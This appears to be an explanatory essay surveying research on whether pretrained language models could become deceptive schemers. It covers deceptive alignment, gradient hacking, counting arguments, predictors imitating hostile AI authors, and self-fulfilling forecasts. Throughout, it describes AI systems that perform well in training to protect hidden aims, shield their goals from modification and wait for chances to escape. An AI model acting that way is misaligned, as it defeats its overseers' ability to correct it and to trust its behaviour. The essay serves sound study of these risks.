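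The depth of open models mostly follows their number of layers and has increased only slowly in recent years, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Much of models' improvement in unwritten reasoning may therefore come from knowing more and using each layer better. Models can also benefit from extra parallel computation. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, adding meaningless text such as a row of numbers before the answer raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

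Ward and colleagues think that three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to make long-term plans to gain power. A planner that predicts well until a good moment to lie has to make this kind of quick judgement before each forecast. The limits of a forward pass don't rule out such a planner, particularly if the long-term plan is already in the weights.

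### What written reasoning changes

When a model writes its reasoning before it answers, each token goes back in at the first layer, so the chain of steps can continue. With ten thousand tokens of reasoning, Gemma 3 27B can carry out a chain of over 100 million steps. The length of software tasks that models can complete with written reasoning has doubled about every six months, roughly twice the rate for unwritten reasoning.

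During ordinary pretraining, a network must predict each next token of text it didn't write in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps, so the limit on depth applies to every prediction that training rewards. Later training can teach a model to reason at length, but its intermediate results must pass through text that people can read to get from the last layer back to the first. This makes a long hidden calculation harder, though a model might learn to encode one in text that looks harmless.

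Other designs can extend the chain without producing readable text. In a recurrent network, the chain grows with the length of the input. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole block of text and then revises it repeatedly. Its hidden chain has at most 23,571 steps if people can understand the intermediate drafts, close to the 21,235 of the corresponding ordinary model, but up to 608,016 if they can't.

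The transformers in Musat's theorem can loop any number of times before they output anything. Musat notes that looped designs are becoming more common, although practical ones still have to stop after a reasonable time. Looped designs weaken two of the reasons to think that networks differ from the universal prior, because they can run longer programs internally and can, in principle, imitate any computer. They don't make those programs any easier to find by gradient descent.

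## Would gradient descent build and keep an optimizer with its own aims?

Training could build a planner directly into a network's weights, without a simulated universe, as long as each stage of the planner's development improved the predictions. The planner would also have to acquire an aim other than accuracy, and keep that aim while training continued to change the weights around it.

### When does it pay to search?

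Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. Training can use its bits to tune a network's direct responses to inputs, or it can use some of them to build a network that searches for a good answer each time it runs. Direct responses have to cover every kind of situation the network may meet, but a search only has to handle the current one.

In their toy model, training supplies $P$ bits, there are $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy, and it takes $f(x)$ bits of training to build a network that does $x$ bits of search. The best value of $x$ is the one that maximizes

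$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

As an example with invented numbers, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$.

| Kinds of situation | Bits of search at the optimum | Bits of tuning for each situation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

With 1,000 kinds of situation, tuning alone would give each one only 10 bits, so the best use of the whole budget is to build a searcher. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One of them, that tuning for one kind of situation doesn't help with others, matters a good deal for language. Sentences vary widely, but they share grammar, facts and style, so a reflex that helps with one usually helps with millions of others.

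A search procedure can also have a shorter description than the solution it finds. For example, the list of turns through one very long maze may take more bits than a general procedure for solving any maze. A training method that prefers short descriptions could therefore produce a maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

Predictors of human text, in particular, have to model people who plan, and they could reuse the same machinery to do their own planning.

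Other features of training work against search. Developers have typically spent far more computation on training a network than on running it once, which favours doing the work during training. Hubinger and colleagues thought chess and Go were exceptions, because the best programs for those games used a hand-written search procedure. A critic replied that the network in one such program, AlphaZero, would probably play very well without the search. Any penalty on running time also discourages search, while memory that persists between steps makes a long search easier.

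The largest obstacle may be what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent needs a path to the planner along which the loss falls fairly steadily, but much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it lowers the loss at all. Parity has a more severe form of this problem, since knowing 19 of the 20 switches doesn't help.

### From a planner to a hidden aim

As with the red doors, two aims that lead to the same behaviour score the same in training, and the wrong one may be easier to reach by small steps. Suppose training rewards light, and pressing a button always turns on a lamp. A network that aims to press buttons has to model how its actions affect the button, but not how the button affects the lamp. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect inner optimizers to start out with proxy aims like this.

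Most proxy aims in a predictor would be harmless. For instance, a network might search for the most coherent continuation of a story. It would predict novels well and transcripts of muddled conversations badly, and further training on transcripts would correct the error.

The correction could fail if the network understood what was happening to it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an inner optimizer that performs well in training only so that training will leave its aim alone, and call this deceptive alignment. They give three conditions for it:

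1. The optimizer's aim extends beyond the next update to its weights.
2. It knows that training is selecting for something, and has some idea of what.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can do something to stop it.

Their example is an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and its developers will correct it only after the first or second run. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its aim and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its aim and can reach B in the other three. Even an agent that couldn't tell which run it was in would do best to choose at random, going to B somewhat more than half the time.

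Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the narrower term "schemer" for an AI that understands its training and does well in it in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith describes two ways training could produce one. An ambitious long-term aim might appear by chance, work well enough at first, and then motivate better and better performance as the network came to understand its situation. Or the network might start with a faulty aim that held back its score, and gradient descent might most easily raise the score by replacing that aim with almost any ambitious one.

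The first route is weak because an ambitious aim gives a network no reason to perform well until the network understands its training, and training penalizes the aim whenever it lowers the network's score. The second route requires every small change from the faulty aim to the ambitious one to improve performance, but a half-formed plan to deceive the trainers doesn't obviously do that. Carlsmith treats this as an open problem for the argument.

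### What would hold the aim in place?

Suppose a network did get that far. Training goes on changing its weights, and a common form of the update to a weight $w$ is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta\lambda)\,w \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the last term is zero and the weight simply shrinks. With $\eta\lambda$ at one in 100,000, only about 14% of it would remain after 200,000 updates. Anything stored in a network's weights that doesn't help it predict will therefore tend to fade.

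A schemer predicts well because it wants something, so deleting the want would make its predictions worse, and gradient descent would tend to preserve it. But this protects only its having some long-term aim. Any other ambitious aim would motivate the same predictions, so the loss doesn't favour the present one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that once a network is fully deceptive its aim may "crystallize", because it no longer affects the outputs. They make large exceptions for random drift and for any pressure towards simpler or faster computation. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that the aim might drift from one ambitious goal to another for as long as training lasts. A schemer that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, since the future power would go to a successor that wanted something else. Carlsmith adds that if a network's goals are entangled with its skills,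 every improvement to the skills may also alter the goals.

Drift in a schemer's aims is bad for the schemer, but it doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else. If the network drifts among ambitious aims that all motivate scheming, it remains a schemer.

Carlsmith also considers the resources used by the deliberation that Christiano hoped the smallest circuit would leave out. Every forward pass in an ordinary network takes the same time, so the deliberation adds no time, but it uses neurons and layers that could otherwise improve the network's predictions.

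If bypassing the schemer's deliberation improved each forecast by only a billionth of a bit, the improvement would still total 10,000 bits over ten trillion tokens. A Bayesian learner would then favour the honest network by a factor of $2^{10{,}000}$, unless the schemer saved a comparable number of bits elsewhere. Gradient descent is less sure to find this improvement, because it can do so only if small changes lead there, and a billionth of a bit is easily lost in the noise of a single update. Hubinger and colleagues also think that a network might keep deliberating because no path of steady improvement would remove the deliberation. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs any benefit to training from the simplicity of a schemer's aim. Developers may be able to increase that disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or by making real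 opportunities to escape hard to tell from traps.

### Could a schemer protect itself?

Hubinger and colleagues mention one possible defence, now known as gradient hacking. A deceptive network might make itself brittle, so that its predictions got worse whenever its aim changed. Gradient descent would then preserve the aim, because every change to it would raise the loss.

A small calculation shows one difficulty. Let $g$ be a weight that encodes the aim, let $g_0$ be the value the network wants to keep, and let $s$ be the strength of the shield. The loss is then

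$$L = L_0 + s\,(g-g_0)^2$$

If $g$ stayed at exactly $g_0$, the shield would add no loss. But updates are noisy, because each one uses only a small sample of the data. If $g$ fluctuates around $g_0$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss is $L_0+s\sigma^2$, which falls as $s$ falls. Gradient descent therefore gradually removes the shield. As the shield weakens, $g$ fluctuates more, which speeds up the removal.

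A mechanism that shields the aim from gradient descent would last only if it consisted of weights that the network also needs for prediction. That could happen if the aim were deeply entangled with useful skills. The mechanism would still have to block every combination of weight changes that could remove the aim without making predictions worse. Gradient descent changes all the weights together, so a change to the aim that would harm prediction on its own might be harmless when other weights compensate for it. The network would also have to develop this protection without being able to read its own weights. It can't control its training data during pretraining, so it can influence an update only through its predictions and the internal computation that produces them.

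Gradient descent might keep such an optimizer partly because it only lowers the loss, whether or not that removes bad aims. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when a deceptive network makes a mistake, the resulting update could improve its aim, or it could improve its planning so that it no longer makes detectable mistakes. A network also has more influence when its own actions generate the data, as in later training on tasks, because no reward can reinforce an action it never tries. However, Hubinger and colleagues called their discussion speculative, and gradient hacking during pretraining seems to need a great deal of skill for very little control.

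### Demons in imperfect search

Something that shields itself might also arise without any planning. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed this under the name "demons in imperfect search". A ball rolling down a bumpy slope illustrates the idea. The ball responds only to the ground directly beneath it, so a ridge can steer it sideways. If some ridges steer the ball to places where the same ridges are stronger, they will keep controlling its path, and the ridges that do this best will come to dominate. The ball then follows the ridges at the expense of getting downhill. One of Wentworth's examples is metabolism. Chemical reactions tend to use up free energy, but evolution selects for organisms that hold some of it back for their own use.

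A reader gave an example from EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering useful rules of thumb. One rule it found inserted its own name as the creator of other successful rules, so the program used it more often. The same reader doubted that this differed from an ordinary dead end. Wentworth answered that a demon requires selection, in which obstacles compete and those best at steering the search win.

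Another reader tested the idea on a mathematical landscape with 17 coordinates. The loss is

$$L(x) = -x_0 + \epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j\,h_j(x)$$

The first term makes a steady slope, so the ball should move towards larger $x_0$. Each $h_j$ is a pattern of hills and dips, built from five randomly chosen waves, that repeats forever in every direction. Because $\epsilon$ is only 0.0025, the hills and dips are too small to matter at first. But the model multiplies each pattern $h_j$ by its own coordinate, $x_j$. If the ball is in a dip of pattern 7, where $h_7$ is negative, increasing $x_7$ lowers the loss and makes every dip of pattern 7 deeper.

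The reader ran 5,000 steps of gradient descent with a fixed step length and a little random noise. For about 2,500 steps, $x_0$ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself, and several coordinates rose sharply. By about step 4,000, the hills had become steep enough to cancel the main slope and trap the ball in a valley.

It is less clear how much selection was involved. Some random landscapes produced no demon. Somebody else got a similar result with stronger hills and only a single pattern, so there was no competition between patterns. They suspected that the ball was just getting caught on the first ridge that pointed the right way. In a version with 1,000 patterns, the ball also seemed to be heading into a trap. The model's builder called it contrived and said it didn't show how common demons are, since the feedback was built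 into the formula.

The demon also differs from a schemer in its effect on the loss. It stops the ball from getting downhill, which in a real training run would show up as a loss that stopped falling, whereas a schemer would have a low loss. The model is evidence that local search can strengthen a pattern that works against the search, but nothing in the model represents the future or has a reason to wait.

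### What does a fixed text reward?

Pretraining never rewards an attempt to change the world, because the next word is already fixed in the training text and no prediction can change it. A traffic forecast, by contrast, can make itself true or false, since drivers who hear it may take another road. A network that distorted its predictions during pretraining to influence somebody would only raise its loss.

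Pretraining doesn't necessarily penalize a network for having its own aims. A scheming network that gives its best forecast for every word of the training text is penalized only for the capacity its scheming wastes. Because the training text is fixed, training gives the network no direct incentive to form aims about the world. Such aims could arise only indirectly, for example if the network reused its machinery for predicting people who have them.

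An aim that extends beyond the next update is the hardest of the three conditions for deceptive alignment to explain in pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues think it would most plausibly come from a training setup that requires it, such as one where actions have lasting consequences or the agent has to plan from one episode to the next. Predictions made during pretraining have no such consequences. Knowledge of training is much easier to get. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that receives news about AI to help it forecast technology shares, and works out its own situation from that news. A large collection of recent text contains many descriptions of how developers train language models. It also contains the fact that training ends and people then use the model, which the third condition requires.

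Training on tasks after pretraining changes the first condition most. When developers reward a model for fixing software or running a project over many hours, its outputs affect what happens next, and planning ahead raises its score. Hubinger, who takes deceptive alignment very seriously in general, considers it unlikely but not impossible in a model that has only been pretrained.

### The counting argument

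If nobody can follow training in detail, perhaps we can reason about where it is likely to end. The general pattern, given in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), is that we should expect an X when a space contains many more Xs than Ys and we have no strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that an AI without hidden aims needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any ambitious goal, because doing well in training would serve it. Most networks that do well would therefore be schemers, so training would probably find one.

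Carlsmith calls this the "strict" version and doesn't rely on it. In *The counting argument for scheming*, an extract from his report, he says he can't yet make sense of the step from "there are more of them" to "training probably selects one". He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so we should give that outcome a substantial probability unless we have some explanation of why it wouldn't happen.

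Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) is more specific about what to count. Hubinger says researchers don't understand the inductive biases of machine learning very well, and considers two possibilities separately. Training might have high path dependence, where the result depends on the order in which a network learns things, or low path dependence, where only the properties of the finished network matter, mainly its simplicity.

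For that second world, Hubinger compares networks to people who obey God for different reasons. Christ has the same values as God, and there is essentially one way to do that. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and there are several ways to point to the Bible. Blaise Pascal obeys because it is prudent, and someone who obeys for that reason can care about anything. Because there are so many possible Pascals, specifying one should take fewer bits than specifying a Christ or a Luther.

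### If this worked, networks would never generalize

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes must answer new questions correctly, while one that has only memorized its training data can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more possible networks that memorize, so training should nearly always produce one.

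They work this out for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 examples right. The fraction of these that also get even half of the remaining sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute, yet networks do learn to add.

Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that ordinary networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for failing on questions outside the training set. These networks got nearly everything right in training but did no better than chance on a test. In one case they were close neighbours of the network that normal training found, which scored 98.5% on the same test.

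Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we know of no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50% chance. They conclude that we can learn nothing about which networks training selects by counting.

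The usual answer is to count settings of the weights instead of functions, because a shorter solution leaves more bits free, as it did for bounded programs. For example, if a network were a computer file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, a table that memorizes the training data might fill half of it. The other 4 million bits would be free, so $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ files would contain that table. A general program for addition might need only 8,000 bits, so $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ files would contain it. By this count, far more settings produce general solutions than memorized ones, which fits the bias towards simple functions that researchers have measured in random networks.

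So the parody refutes an argument that counts functions, but counting settings of the weights gives the right prediction about generalization. Hubinger says his argument was always about settings. Belrose replied that a version weighted by how developers actually initialize networks no longer relies on indifference, so it shouldn't be called a counting argument. That dispute is largely about words, but anyone making the argument now has to show that schemers occupy more of the weight space than honest networks, and nobody has measured this.

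### The same networks, counted four ways

Suppose a network has 40 bits of weights. An honest solution fixes 20 of them and leaves 20 free. A schemer's machinery fixes $m$ bits, and another 10 bits encode one of 1,024 possible goals. Each goal leads to different behaviour after training.

| What we count | Honest | Scheming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different behaviours | 1 | 1,024 | Scheming wins by 1,024 to 1 |
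| All settings, if $m$ is 15 | 1,048,576 | 33,554,432 | Scheming wins by 32 to 1 |
| Settings for the most common single behaviour, if $m$ is 15 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 | Honesty wins by 32 to 1 |
| All settings, if $m$ is 22 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | Honesty wins by 4 to 1 |

The number of goals makes no difference to the total number of scheming settings. Each goal takes 10 bits to specify, which divides its share by 1,024, and there are 1,024 goals, which multiplies the total by the same amount. If an honest solution fixes $h$ bits, the ratio of scheming to honest settings is

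$$q\cdot 2^{\,h-m}$$

where $q$ is the fraction of goals that would motivate scheming. The table assumes that all of them would. If only one in 1,024 were ambitious enough and long-term enough, honesty would win by 32 to 1 even with $m$ at 15.

In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader made a similar point with strings. A list of possible goals starting from "aardvark" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". But "the goal is", followed by whatever is in memory, is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness". The counting argument and the simplicity argument are therefore the same, and both depend on whether the schemer's machinery takes fewer bits than the honest solution.

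It is hard to see how gradient descent could build and keep an optimizer with its own aims in a pure predictor. An honest predictor needs knowledge of the world and a way to turn it into forecasts. A schemer needs both, plus a planner, an aim, and a connection between that aim and predicting well. A forward pass is too short to grow all this from a few simple laws, so the schemer can't save bits the way agents in the universal prior could. If planning helps to compress the network's knowledge, an honest network can plan too, with accuracy as its aim.

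The comparison is closer for an AI that has learned to carry out long tasks, because it needs a planner whether or not it is honest. The reader who made the point about strings argued that once we assume an AI is capable of long-term deception, the complexity of those abilities no longer counts against scheming. That leaves the length of the aim's description, where Carlsmith expects only a small difference. A schemer has to understand honesty, human values and reward in as much detail as an honest AI does, so it can save bits only on the instruction that makes one of these concepts its goal. The schemer's extra reasoning counts against that saving, and the result could go either way by a few bits. Carlsmith also notes that people often don't specify which kind of simplicity they mean or in what sense training selects for it. Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down the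 algorithm, which may differ from what gradient descent favours.

### What does success at generalizing tell us?

Belrose and Pope could still be right that deep learning's record is evidence against scheming. Carlsmith answered them with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should think he quite likely went to a Chinese one. Then we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that is weak evidence about his taste in food.

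A fact about Bob's preferences that covers both choices would help. For neural networks, the obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, which explains why they generalize, but our original question was whether it also favours honest aims. Belrose and Pope offer more specific biases. One is a bias toward steady outputs, which random networks already show, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard. Both biases probably make scheming somewhat less likely. But a language model already has to change its forecast sharply when a single "not" appears in a sentence, so neither bias makes scheming impossible.

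One experiment on goals is mildly reassuring. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. But this agent didn't know it was being trained, whereas a schemer would have known and collected the coin wherever it was.

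Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals in the sense the argument needs. They describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Avoiding lawsuits could be called the system's inner objective. Given more and more plans to choose from, they expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, rather than to start blackmailing the management. This is a good reason not to assume that any search using an internal score will act in the world to raise that score. It is less convincing for systems that plan as people do. In Carlsmith's example, someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York, and their goal is plainly part of the explanation.

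### Which systems the estimates describe

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, and Belrose and Pope suggest perhaps 0.1%. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argues that it is under 1%. None of these estimates applies to a network that has only learned to predict text. Carlsmith's is for a model that is somewhat better than human level, consistently pursues goals, understands its situation, and has had further training with human feedback on long and varied real-world tasks. Wheaton also assumes further training, in which the model learns to follow directions within ethical limits, and lists goal-directed behaviour first among the four properties deceptive alignment would need.

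The order of the two kinds of training matters too. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that, before a model understands its situation, training penalizes ambitious aims that lower its score. He suggests using adversarial training in that period to remove them. But a model trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models may understand its situation before its first task. In that case, the aims it develops from training on tasks would form in a network that could already work out why to hide them.

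## Could an accurate predictor pass on the aims of an agent it is predicting?

A predictor with no aims of its own can still write what a schemer would write. Suppose someone gives a pretrained language model the first half of a program and asks for the rest. If the model infers that the author was an AI that hides security flaws in its code, the most accurate continuation contains one. No agent is steering the model, which is only predicting what the author would write, but the resulting program can still harm whoever runs it.

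This argument rests on much weaker assumptions than the earlier ones. The predictor only has to be good at guessing who wrote a text, and somebody has to act on what it writes. Nobody has to take over the predictor, and gradient descent doesn't have to build a planner.

### Guessing the author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will record. The model's "camera" is the procedure that collects text from the world and turns it into training data. The model treats a prompt as text that has appeared in front of this camera, and infers what sort of author probably produced it. Users can specify only the text, not the facts behind it. Adding a statement that a careful human wrote the document therefore doesn't rule out an AI author, because an AI could have written that statement too.

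A prompt set in the future makes an AI author more likely, because AIs will write a growing share of all text. A prompt that asks for exceptional work does too. For example, a brilliant game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this in a version of GPT-3.5. After it wrote an article about the future of AI, it completed the words "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When the same words came before the article, it gave the name Sophia. This is weak evidence, because developers had trained this version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

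An example with invented numbers shows how far a prompt can shift the odds. Suppose a predictor believes that people write 98.9% of research papers, honest AIs write 1% and scheming AIs write 0.1%. A user asks for a paper that solves a famous open problem. One in a million human papers does that, compared with one in a thousand papers from either kind of AI. Bayes' rule, which also updates the predictor's hypotheses, gives the last column of the table.

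| Author | Share of all papers | Chance of a solution | Product, in millionths | Share after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.989 | 8.2% |
| Honest AIs | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 83.4% |
| Scheming AIs | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 8.3% |

The chance that the author is a schemer has risen from one in a thousand to about one in twelve, although the prompt didn't mention AI. So a program that samples a single continuation would imitate a schemer about one time in twelve.

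Honest AIs still outnumber schemers by ten to one, as they did before the prompt. For work far beyond human ability, the first row hardly matters and the danger depends almost entirely on that ratio. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that asking a predictor for such work is safe if future AIs are likely to be safe anyway and dangerous if they aren't, so without some further precaution, doing so doesn't reduce the overall risk.

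The predictor only needs to know that a scheming superintelligence could exist and to guess what it would write. It doesn't need to have seen one or to be one. A human researcher who tried hard to write as a hostile superintelligence would also be a bad source of advice. However, an imitation can't be more skilful than the imitator, so a model that can't construct a subtle flaw can't imitate a schemer that does. A schemer might also have no reason to sabotage this particular paper. If only one in ten schemers would sabotage it, the chance of sabotage in the example falls below 1%.

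Most people now use models trained to reply as an AI assistant, so the author being predicted is an AI from the start. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues called it highly unsafe to ask a predictor to predict an AI. The results since then have been better than that warning might suggest. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which its author first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned". The internet is full of stories about treacherous machines, but they evidently don't make every AI character treacherous. However, these models had also been trained extensively in how to behave.

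### Can a better prompt exclude the schemer?

If a prompt suggests a powerful AI, the obvious remedy is to use a prompt that makes one unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even one where a nuclear war has set civilization back but some safety researchers have survived and kept working. The model would then have to predict any later research as the work of people.

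This works only up to a point, because a hostile AI might already exist and have faked the evidence of the disaster. Let $b$ be the probability that the model gives to such an AI, $s$ the chance that this AI would fake exactly what the prompt describes, and $c$ the chance that the same things would happen without it. If $b$ is small, the odds of a hidden AI after the prompt are about

$$\frac{b\,s}{c}$$

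Suppose $b$ is one in 10,000, the disaster has a probability of one in 100, and people would solve the problem one time in 1,000 if it happened. Then $c$ is one in 100,000. If the AI would certainly fake the evidence, the odds are ten to one that it wrote the solution. Adding more unlikely details to exclude AI reduces $c$ further and makes those odds worse.

The result depends heavily on $s$. Hubinger and colleagues take it to be roughly one, because a superintelligence that knew what people would put in their prompts could arrange for the world to match them. But it would need a reason to do so, and it could do many other things instead. If $s$ is one in 1,000, the odds become a hundred to one in favour of human authors.

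Training only on old text would reduce $b$, since few people would suspect that a superintelligence was active in, say, 1995, but the model would know nothing about later events. Developers could instead keep recent text and remove everything an AI wrote, in the hope that the model learns that the text it predicts never comes from an AI. Missing a few AI-written documents could prevent the model from learning this. A hostile AI could also persuade a person to write what it wanted.

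Users could accept that the predicted author will be an AI and try to make it trustworthy by writing a prompt that describes laboratories cooperating closely and using a safe method to build AI. To do this, they would need some idea of what a safe method would be. If the model predicts with high confidence that the method in the prompt would fail, it may treat the prompt as evidence of error or manipulation.

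Another approach is to split a large task into pieces that people could plausibly have done. The pieces have to stay separate, because if a user feeds a year's worth of predicted research back into the model as though it had appeared overnight, that is even stronger evidence that an AI produced it. Running the model many times also gives it more chances to imitate a schemer. If each run independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the first imitation takes about a hundred runs on average.

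Users could also use only output that a computer can check, such as formal proofs. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought this would help little, because people could state almost none of the tasks they cared about in a checkable form. People can now state more tasks this way, especially in mathematics and software. But a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that the program does what its user wants.

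The simplest advice is not to ask for better work than the model can produce, because doing so makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the answer. A user could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any prompt can safely get work that no conceivable human society could produce, because the model would have to attribute it to an AI.

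### When the imitated agent is an ideal predictor

The author a model imitates could also be another predictor. Suppose someone asks a language model whether an unfamiliar machine is safe to switch on. The model could estimate the machine's safety directly, or it could have learned to estimate what an ideal predictor would answer. The two methods give the same result whenever the ideal predictor is right.

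Now suppose the model has learned the argument that simulated civilizations can steer the universal prior, and accepts it. If it expects those civilizations to want the machine switched on, it expects the ideal predictor to answer "safe", so it gives the same answer. This can happen even if a forward pass has too little computation to simulate a civilization, because the model only has to follow the argument.

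This version is less convincing than the one about AI authors, because much real text comes from AIs and none comes from an ideal predictor. During pretraining, a model that estimated that the ideal predictor was probably wrong would also do better to ignore it, and a model that never represented it would use less computation. However, the two methods might differ only on decisions unlike anything in the training text, and then training couldn't correct a model that used the wrong one.

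### Forecasts that make themselves true

So far the forecast has been about a text that doesn't depend on it. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change the outcome. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth, and argues that we shouldn't assume such predictions are faultless just because they are true. Treutlein and Hudson treat the problem as a special case of performative prediction, in which predictions affect what they predict.

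Suppose a trusted predictor publishes the probability $p$ that a bank will fail this month. If $p$ is 50% or less, depositors leave their money where it is and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If $p$ is higher, they rush to withdraw it and the bank has a 98% chance of failing. In symbols,

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0.02 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ 0.98 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A forecast $p$ is accurate if $f(p)=p$, which makes it a fixed point of $f$. The two fixed points are 2% and 98%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because the bank would then fail only 2% of the time.

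The accurate forecasts, a 2% and a 98% chance of failure, both have an expected log loss of 0.14 bits, so the score gives no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank standing. But if a run on the bank makes the chance of failure 99.9% instead of 98%, forecasting 99.9% has an expected loss of only 0.011 bits, about a twelfth of the loss from forecasting 2%. A predictor that chose its forecast for the best expected score would then ruin the bank, even with no wish to harm anyone, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than probable survival.

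Hubinger and colleagues worry about this on a much larger scale. Very predictable worlds are often bad. For example, dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast looked terrible, but their refusal only favours predictable futures that look good to whoever reads the forecast. Even a bad-looking forecast is sometimes hard to resist. If a trusted predictor forecasts a fall in a share price, each shareholder does better by selling at once, although all of them would be better off if nobody sold.

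### When does training favour influence?

Pretraining on fixed text never rewards a predictor for its influence, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it doesn't teach the predictor to disregard that influence either. The training data would need cases where accounting for its own influence made a forecast worse, and it has none. How the predictor treats forecasts that people will read therefore depends on how it generalizes. Its training text certainly includes accounts of people who allowed for the effects of their own predictions.

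The situation changes if developers publish forecasts, wait for the outcomes and train on those. In the bank example, the simplest procedure moves each forecast towards what happened. If the predictor starts by forecasting a 30% chance of failure, depositors stay calm, few banks fail and the forecast settles at 2%. If it starts at 60%, the forecast causes runs and settles at 98%. This procedure can leave a predictor stuck at a harmful outcome, even though it doesn't search for the more predictable one.

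Selection by score is more dangerous. Suppose a company tries a hundred predictors in a hundred cities and keeps those with the lowest loss. If bank runs make failure 99.9% certain, the company will tend to keep the predictors that cause runs. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the accuracy of its published forecasts creates the same pressure, because the reward depends partly on how the forecast affected the outcome.

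Developers can remove this pressure by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. In one design, called a counterfactual oracle, a random device sometimes hides the answer, and the predictor forecasts what will happen when it is hidden. Users can also ask an existing model what would happen if the device hid its answer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that if answers are very rarely hidden, the model may treat a hidden answer as a sign that someone has tampered with the device. They also warn that a hidden forecast can still affect the world if other AIs guess it and act on it.

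*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) describes the ideal as a "consequence-blind" predictor, one that ignores its forecast's effects when choosing what to forecast. It has only one valid answer because it treats the rest of the world as fixed. In the bank example, that answer would be 2% if depositors stay calm when they see no forecast. But publishing a blind predictor's forecast can make the forecast wrong. If a road will be jammed unless drivers hear a warning, a blind predictor warns of a jam, the drivers stay away, and the road is clear. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that training produces a blind predictor.

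### Does reading about bad AIs make a model behave badly?

Text about AI could also become self-fulfilling through training. A model that has to play an AI assistant may learn how AIs behave from its training text, where many of them lie, scheme or refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on different amounts of such text.

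Their four main models each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. One model got the ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of terms related to AI, about 9% of the web text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as imitation news articles, research papers and film summaries. In one model's set, AIs in high-stakes situations choose the harmful action, while in the other's they choose the good one and the documents explain why.

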